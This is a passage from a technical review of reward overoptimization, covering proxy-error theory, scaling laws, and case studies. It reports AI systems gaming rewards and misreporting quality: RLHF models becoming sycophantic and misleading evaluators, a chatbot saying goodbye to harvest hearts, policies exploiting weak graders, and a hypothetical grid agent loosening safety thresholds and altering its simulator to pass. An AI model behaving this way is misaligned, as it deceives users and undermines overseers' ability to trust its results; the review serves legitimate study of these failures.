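Developers usually restrain training with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. This may not help when the scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the share of outputs scoring above t is 1/t³. A policy could raise the share scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand and leave the relative frequencies of the rest unchanged. The average score would rise by about 15, but the KL divergence would be only 0.02. The average target value would barely move, since 99.9% of the outputs would be as before. If the tail were exponential, raising the share above 10,000 to one in a thousand would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

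The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would score very highly. If a policy produced the highest-scoring text from this search 1% of the time, it would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the cause of overoptimization with these models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

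A grader with a fixed top score can't have heavy-tailed errors when the target is bounded too, but bounded errors can also do harm. Suppose the target is standard normal and the proxy measures it perfectly, except that 1% of outputs trigger a bug that adds 10 points whatever their quality:

| n | Chance that the selected output has the bug | Target value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 0.10 |
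| 10 | 10% | 1.39 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.09 | 6.34 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.83 | 8.66 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 1.50 | 10.00 |

With 10 draws, best-of-n usually picks the best of ten normal outputs. With 200, at least one output probably has the bug and wins regardless of its quality. With 1,000, about ten outputs have the bug, and the best of those ten wins, so the target recovers. This agrees with another theorem from Kwa and colleagues, under which the target eventually rises without limit if the error is independent and has a very light tail. The theorem doesn't rule out an earlier fall.

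### Errors that depend on quality

Optimizing the proxy can work much less well if its errors depend on the target value, even when they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which outputs with a target value between −1 and 1 get noise with a standard deviation of 2, and the proxy scores all other outputs exactly. The average target value is about 0.9 among outputs that score 2, but only 0.45 among those that score 3 and 0.3 among those that score 4. It falls because mediocre outputs with large positive errors increasingly outnumber good ones at higher scores. Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually tends to 1, because the mediocre outputs closest to 1 need the least noise to score highly, but it still can't grow without limit as it would with independent noise.

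Wahi works through a case with only five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting probability | Target | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy is nearly right about the three common outputs and badly wrong about the two rare ones. Across the starting policy's outputs, its correlation with the target is 0.93. Best-of-n gives:

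| n | Proxy | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of overoptimization "extremal", meaning that the relationship between proxy and target changes at extreme scores. An ordinary validation sample could easily miss the problem. If a developer checked 100 outputs from the starting policy, there would be a 61% chance that none was e.

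Errors on common outputs can also do damage. Wahi's second proxy overrates the most common output, a, giving it 0.90. Best-of-4 under that proxy is enough to reduce the target from 0.31 to 0.05.

### The shape of the curve

Khalaf and colleagues explain these curves by converting each proxy score to its percentile among the starting policy's scores. The output that best-of-n selects has an average percentile of n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one draw, 91% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Raising n therefore tends to select outputs at higher percentiles, and the target score rises or falls depending on its average value at those percentiles.

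They describe four possible curves. The target can keep improving, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), fall and then rise ("reward grokking"), or decline from the start. They say that the curve turns at most once for any bounded target, but this also requires the average target value to turn at most once as the proxy score rises. The bug example doesn't meet this condition, and its curve rises, falls and rises again. Capping its target values at ±5 would bound them and barely change the figures. Their rule for predicting the curve from its behavior at the lowest and highest percentiles can also fail, because n starts at 1. If the target peaks at a low percentile, even a single draw may be past the best point.

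With these results and trusted labels for a sample of the starting policy's outputs, a developer can calculate the whole curve and choose n before selecting anything. Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm for this, HedgeTune. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which chooses among the n outputs at random but favors high scores. In a simulation where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of responses, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. But at large n, the curve depends on very few labeled outputs. Best-of-1,000 selects mostly from the top fraction of a percent, and a sample of 1,000 labeled outputs contains only about one from the top 0.1%.

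### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy that correctly measures everything it covers can still do harm by leaving something out, if a policy can sacrifice what is left out to get more of what is measured. Suppose a policy has 100 units of effort to divide between program features that a grader checks and those it ignores, such as readability. Let the target be √(effort on checked features) + √(effort on ignored features), so that each kind has diminishing returns, and let the proxy be the first term alone.

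| Effort on checked features | Proxy | Target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 12.65 | −9.49 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | −7.07 |
| 90 | 9.49 | 12.65 | −3.16 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

Optimization helps at first because the starting policy neglected the features the proxy measures. It later does harm by taking effort from the features the proxy omits. At the end the target is at its lowest, but the gap is exactly zero because the proxy omits readability and none is left. An evaluator who looked only at the final policy would therefore conclude that the proxy was perfect. The warning sign is that the gap rose 9.49 points from a negative starting value to reach zero.

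Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing a proxy with omissions of this kind can push the target arbitrarily low. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that this result assumes diminishing returns and rising costs. If effort on readability took nothing away from other qualities, optimizing the proxy would give the policy no reason to reduce that effort.

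### Can any proxy be safe for every policy?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a target hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the target. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the target score.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores one plan above another that the owner thinks is better. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

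Language models sample their outputs, and training can adjust the probabilities by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the target does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. A proxy can therefore rank every individual output correctly and still be hackable. Suppose three outputs have target values of 0, 0.6 and 1 and proxy scores of 0, 0.4 and 1. A policy that always produces the middle output has a target value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 0.4. A policy that produces the worst and best outputs with equal probability averages 0.5 on both. The proxy ranks the second policy above the first, which reverses the target's ranking.

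Skalse and colleagues showed that some other unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line. For instance, if three policies take a given action never, half of the time and always, any reward ranks them in that order, in reverse or all equal.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. For example, best-of-n with the three-output proxy always selects what the target would select, because it uses only the ranking of individual outputs, which is the same for both. The definition also counts pairs of policies that no training run would ever visit. The theorem rules out a proxy that is safe against every possible search, but it doesn't show how likely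 a particular search is to go wrong.

### Proxies that correlate with the target

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a looser definition, based on how designers choose proxies in practice. For example, in a simulation where a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic, the target is a short total commute time, and average speed is a natural proxy because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. The paper therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the target under the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the target than the starting policy did.

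In Wahi's first example, best-of-100 counts as reward hacking because the target ends at 0.29, below its starting value of 0.31. Best-of-50 doesn't, because the target is past its peak but still above its starting value, at 0.40. The second proxy has a correlation of −0.43 with the target, so it isn't a proxy by this definition.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Rescale the proxy and the target so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy. If their correlation is r, then

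proxy = r × target + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the target under the starting policy. A new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the sum over all outputs of (new probability − old probability)² / old probability. It follows that

gain in target ≥ ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ) / r

In Wahi's first example, the formula guarantees that best-of-8 raises the target by at least 0.30, and the actual rise is 0.37. For best-of-100, it guarantees only that the target falls by no more than 0.13, and the actual fall is 0.02. A developer can also use the formula as a penalty during training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a more weakly correlated proxy needs a stronger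 penalty.

Chi-squared divergence rises much more than KL divergence when a policy makes a very rare output common. The policy that exploited heavy tails had a KL divergence of 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million. Laidlaw and colleagues found that optimizing the proxy alone left the target below its starting level in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. Penalizing divergence from the starting policy prevented this decline and still allowed improvement, and the chi-squared penalty often worked better. For agents that act over many steps, they measure divergence over the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions.

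### How far the policy has moved

KL divergence does limit the change in the gap if the error is bounded. Wahi gives the bound:

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(KL/2)

M is the difference between the largest and smallest possible errors. The inequality holds because moving a share of the probability from some outputs to others can change the average error by at most that share times M, and a standard result limits the share to √(KL/2).

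For a grader that only passes or fails outputs, the error is +1 for a false pass and −1 for a false failure, so M is 2. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 can then change the gap by at most 0.20. Best-of-2, with a divergence of up to 0.19, can change it by up to 0.62. For best-of-4, the bound exceeds 1 and is almost uninformative. The bound is therefore useful only for very small changes to a policy.

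Even then, you can't tell from distance alone which of two policies is more dangerous. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all with a target value of 0. The proxy assigns 1 to the second output and 0 to the others, so the starting gap is 0.33.

| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL divergence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Farther | 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
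| Nearer | 0.33, 0.40, 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The farther policy moves away from the proxy's mistake, while the nearer one moves toward it. Wahi does show that if one method can reach every policy that another can, the first method's worst possible gap is at least as large as the second's, but a real search may never find that worst case.

### Very large outcome spaces

All of these examples involve a limited number of outputs or a modest number of draws. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that can bring about a vast range of outcomes and perfectly optimizes a fixed reward over them. In one hypothetical example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for few outages and good results in a simulator. An incompetent agent would do little harm, because nobody would accept its code. A very capable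 one might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that its code still passes.

They prove that the proxy must contain at least (1/p) × D bits of information about the target for the agent to stay above a safety threshold. p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold is above what the agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary reward. The designer must identify acceptable outcomes without knowing which will be attainable, so the proxy needs to cover about 1/p of them.

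The bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for arbitrary rewards and p equal to one in a billion, it comes to 2.3 billion bits, or about 300 megabytes. That is a large but not astronomical amount of human feedback. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitive amounts by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes.

The proof also assumes that the target values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. In an extension, Marklund and colleagues allow known groups of outcomes to share a value, but argue that this may not help much if the outcomes in a group tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The result is a serious warning about perfectly optimizing a fixed reward, but it doesn't show that today's systems do this. They also prove that however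 little information the designer can convey, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization do better on average than no optimization, given some variation between the best uninformed policies. They suggest updating the reward during use as another way to avoid the problem.

### Who searches, how hard and over what

Recidivism tools, RLHF and repeated sampling all use imperfect labels, but they put very different pressure on them.

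| | Fitted risk score | Policy trained on preferences | Policy sampled many times against a fixed grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | A fitting program looks for the best predictor of the label | A training program looks for replies that score well | A selection program looks for the highest-scoring draw |
| How hard | Until predictions of the label stop improving | Many updates, usually with a KL penalty | n draws, which limit the KL divergence |
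| Over what | Ways to combine recorded facts about a fixed set of people | Any text the model can produce | Outputs the unchanged model already produces |

Fitting a risk score doesn't enlarge the average gap, because a well-fitted score has the same average as the labels, though it may distribute the error differently among people. Selection begins when someone acts on the scores. The hospital program automatically identified the top 3% of patients, a group whose KL divergence from the whole patient population was about 3.5, as much as with best-of-90 sampling. But the program could only choose among existing patients, so it couldn't create a new kind of patient whose costs are high for no medical reason. The labels can still get worse if decisions affect what gets recorded, as when police patrols affect which crimes are recorded.

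A policy trained on preferences has no such fixed pool. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization pushes the policy toward replies that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the scores are least reliable. They blame compressing complex human aims into a single score. Compression doesn't have to cause errors, since a single score can rank outputs perfectly, but training can find any errors it does cause. Researchers have fitted scaling laws to how the target changes as this happens.

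With repeated sampling, a pass-or-fail grader limits the harm from optimization because all passing outputs tie. If a model is right a third of the time and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the proxy score approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, and the share of correct answers rises from 33% to 60%. The gap widens from 17 points and levels off at 40. But if the model is right only 1% of the time, nearly everything the judge accepts is wrong, so the share of correct answers levels off at 3% while the proxy score still approaches 100%.

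## How does the gap change when a model is trained on human preferences?

Researchers have to judge a policy's outputs at many stages of training to plot the target against the amount of optimization. Human judgments are too expensive to collect on that scale, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model's scores as the target instead. This let them measure the gap for every policy they optimized.

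### A reward model in place of people

The labeling model had 6 billion parameters. It compared 100,000 pairs of replies and always labeled the higher-scoring reply as the better one. Gao and colleagues used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimized policies against those models by best-of-n or reinforcement learning. They then rescaled the scores to make them comparable, setting the starting policy's average to zero.

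The proxy score kept rising, while the target rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the target followed these curves:

best-of-n: target = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: target = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. A larger a makes the early gains faster, and a larger b makes them end sooner.

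For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). The target peaks there at a²/(4b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the target peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d, and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. Since KL divergence is d², best-of-n loses all its gains at 4 times the divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

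Some invented constants show how sensitive the peak is to b:

| Method | a | b | KL at the peak | Target at the peak | KL where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 | 16 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 6 | 1.25 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 20 | 1.79 | 148 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.32 | 70 | 2.68 | 518 |

Reducing b by a fifth moves the peak from a KL of 4 to about 6 for best-of-n, but from 20 to 70 for reinforcement learning. A developer who wanted to stop training at the peak would need a very accurate estimate of b.

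Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

The gap widened even while the target was improving. Beyond small values of d, the proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. If it grows as c × d, the gap under best-of-n is (c − a) × d + b × d². Gao and colleagues attribute the part that grows with d to selection for noise, and the part that grows with d² mostly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data.

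Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the target's peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and with nearly the same gap.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Results also differ between studies that use the same method. *APLOT* (2025) tested several reward models with best-of-n, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the target. For several of the tested models, the target's score stopped improving or fell once the KL divergence passed 2, which best-of-n reaches at about n = 19.

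Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs, for example with direct preference optimization (DPO), but this doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the target and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length during training did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

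### How much optimization can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. There is a large universe of possible replies, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. A prompt makes each reply suitable with some fixed probability. The starting policy picks suitable replies without regard to their reward. For any policy that uses the preference data,

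gain in target ≤ σ × √( 2 × min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the data, and p is the chance that a given reply suits a given prompt. The gain is relative to the starting policy's average.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways and takes the smaller bound. A standard inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes this bound, giving σ√(2K).

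The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, of which about 2pM suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about replies outside the comparisons, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly 2pM replies, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average.

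If p is 0.01, the bound gives:

| Comparisons | KL beyond which more optimization can't help | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 4.7σ |

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to raise the KL limit in line with log(pM). The policy improves less than the data could support if the limit is lower, and risks overoptimization if it is higher. With ten times as many comparisons, developers can raise the limit by about 2.3, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many draws. But p is a simplified measure of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and developers don't know its value, so the rule is more useful for adjusting a limit that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

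Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and the amount of data are large. Each reply's proxy score is its expected reward given the data, so on average there is no gap for any policy, and the target never falls. The bound explains why gains run out, but the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments must come from reward models whose scores differ from this expected reward.

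To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a labeling model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They scored 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average target score that best-of-n reached with each reward model. They also tried an idealized form of reinforcement learning, which reweights the same replies toward high proxy scores.

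A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest reward model, however, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M) with exact labels and slightly better with noisy ones. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

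The fits are also only indirect evidence for the advice, because they show how the peak gain grows with the data, not whether the best KL limit grows with log(pM). Aouad and colleagues picked the best n using the target scores, which a developer can't do without trusted labels. They trained no policies and used no human preferences, and they name both as future work.

### What a simulated person leaves out

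In all of these experiments, the labeling model is itself a proxy. The full gap has two parts:

proxy − true value = (proxy − labeling model's score) + (labeling model's score − true value)

The experiments measure only the difference between the proxy and the labeling model. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, because labelers may choose replies that only appear to match what they want. If the labeling model overrates flattery, a policy that becomes more flattering will seem to improve when that model scores it. True quality could then peak earlier than the measured score, or never improve at all.

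Labeling models may not match human choices closely. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the model that stood in for human labelers agreed with real people's preferences on 75.2% of held-out comparisons. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because people also disagree with each other. But the policy may exploit any consistent errors in the rest, and this would look like progress in the experiment.

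### Policies judged by people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF study, used human judges. It trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, varied the KL penalty to get different amounts of optimization, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the summaries got worse while the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with the labelers' choices. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured with simulated labels therefore also occurs with human judges.

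This result came from an early version of the reward model, and a policy can improve a lot before it reaches that stage. When a 1.3-billion-parameter policy was trained with the final version, labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The study also shows that optimization can make a metric less accurate even when the metric was not the training target. ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, on summaries from the policy trained on feedback.

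Repeated human ratings may make it possible to forecast the start of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that for small amounts of optimization

gain in human rating ≈ A × d + B × d²

which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n. A is √2 times the correlation between the proxy and the human ratings, times the ratings' standard deviation. If the correlation is 1, A × d equals σ√(2K), the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived. B is the curvature, and a negative B means that the gains are starting to level off. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B.

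Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the curve for the other 70%. Including B made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. But they tested only KL divergences up to 0.10, about half that of best-of-2, so the method can't locate a peak. When they trained a policy with DPO, the gain was only about half what the idealized curve gives, and they measured it with a reward model rather than human judgments.

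### When evaluators approve wrong answers

Human judges' errors can also contribute to the gap. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared people's approval with correctness on reading and programming questions with known answers. Evaluators working under time limits approved more of the models' answers after RLHF, although correctness had barely improved. They also accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, up from 41% to 65% in one of the reading experiments.

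Researchers often cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the setup. In the reading task, the policy had to answer a question about a long story and argue for its answer, but the training code cut the stories so short that the policy usually couldn't have known the answer. GPT-4o rated the remaining text insufficient in 86–88% of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

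Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern, in which the proxy score rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer base model and let the policy reason step by step. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell.

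Wen and colleagues replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that many developers cut long inputs to save computing power and that real evaluators don't have time to check long documents either. The point about evaluators fairly defends using a reward model with limited information, but it doesn't justify hiding the story from the policy, which then had little to learn except how to sound convincing.

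Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming experiment had milder flaws, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of its result. Wen and colleagues' study is still good evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens in well-run RLHF.

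*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of replies that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but the model also made more unverified claims and more often misled with statements that were literally true.

### Hearts and thumbs-ups

Companies can also train on reactions from their users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's chatbot, whose users can put a heart on a reply. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined its score with scores for helpfulness and safety. Before any optimization against the reward model, its average score had a strong correlation (0.95) with the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

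They then trained three policies with different weights on predicted hearts and randomly assigned users to them, with at least a million prompts for each policy:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The policies became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who hadn't ended the conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use a heart to close a pleasant chat.

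The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts are a poor measure of whether a reply was useful. Tests with simulated people can't reveal that part of the gap. The helpfulness score came from another reward model, so the 16% drop is only an estimate of the harm. The smaller increase in hearts is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

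OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the update's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favor agreeable replies, and that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effect worse. This early assessment gives no figures, so it doesn't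 establish how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

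The user trial was a weak check on this update because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the new reward. If users reward agreement, the same error raises both the training score and the trial result. The testers' impressions were less precise but did not depend on those ratings. OpenAI has since said that it will include sycophancy tests in its release process and will block a release over behavior problems even when the trial results look good.

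### Do the usual remedies work?

Gao and colleagues found that the target score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the KL penalty, so the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at any given distance, which widened the gap. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties kept the target score from falling below its starting level. The two results are compatible, because stopping before the decline prevents that loss without raising the peak score.

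A KL limit is also poorly suited to problems like sycophancy. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy can change its behavior substantially. Han and colleagues used KL penalties, but their chatbot still said goodbye too often. They avoided the worst of this by putting less weight on hearts.

Developers can also collect new labels during training and retrain the reward model on the policy's current replies. If they do this at k evenly spaced points and each round follows the same curve, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of b × d × log k. Under these assumptions, ten rounds would make the peak ten times as high. The gain can't grow indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. New labels also correct only the reward model's errors, so if the labelers prefer flattery,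 the labels will favor it in every round.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by giving the policy the lowest one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes ensembles partly because larger reward models also help but aren't always practical. Like panels of model judges, ensembles help only where the models don't share errors, and reward models trained on the same labels or built on the same base model probably share some. The paper tests ensembles with a simulated human, so its results don't show whether they help with errors in human judgment.

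Pessimistic methods lower a reply's score when there is little data about replies like it. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, as long as the comparisons cover the right kinds of replies. Pessimism targets the unfamiliar replies that Gao and colleagues blame for most of the decline, but it does much less about sycophancy. If thousands of users have given a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, a pessimistic reward model has plenty of data about such replies and will still score them highly.

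## How does the gap change when a model is trained against an automated grader?

An automated grader's scores are easier to check during training than human ratings, because a stronger grader can score the same outputs against the same rubric. The stronger grader's scores serve as reference labels and are cheap enough to collect throughout a training run.

### One grader for training, three for checking

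In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. A single grader model scored every response during training, and the reward was the share of the rubric's points it awarded. The grader was the cheap, fairly weak GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no effect on training, then graded responses to test questions with the same rubrics and instructions. Since only the grader differs, any difference between the training grader's score and the panel's must come from how they apply the criteria.

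To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They took the criteria that the training grader credited at one checkpoint but not at the one before, and calculated the share, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. They call this share the exploitation rate. If the newly credited criteria are worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of them, the rate is 40%. The rate is a cautious estimate because a criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as an error.

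| Subject | Training grader | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly passed before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

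With GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, the training score rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then leveled off. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the two scores stayed close. The problem also occurred with larger policies. In medicine, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% under GPT-4o-mini and climbed by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise without false gains becoming more frequent. Suppose the grader newly credits 100 criteria between two early checkpoints, 39 of them wrongly, for a rate of 39%. If it newly credits only 60 between two later checkpoints, and again 39 wrongly, the rate is 65%. So some of the increase may come from the policy running out of real improvements to make. Inconsistent grading also adds to the rate, because a grader that gives different verdicts on similar responses will newly credit some criteria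 when nothing has improved.

HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, was a separate check. The policy trained with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, reached its best HealthBench score, 0.293, at step 200. It was overoptimized after that, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement over the original model. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

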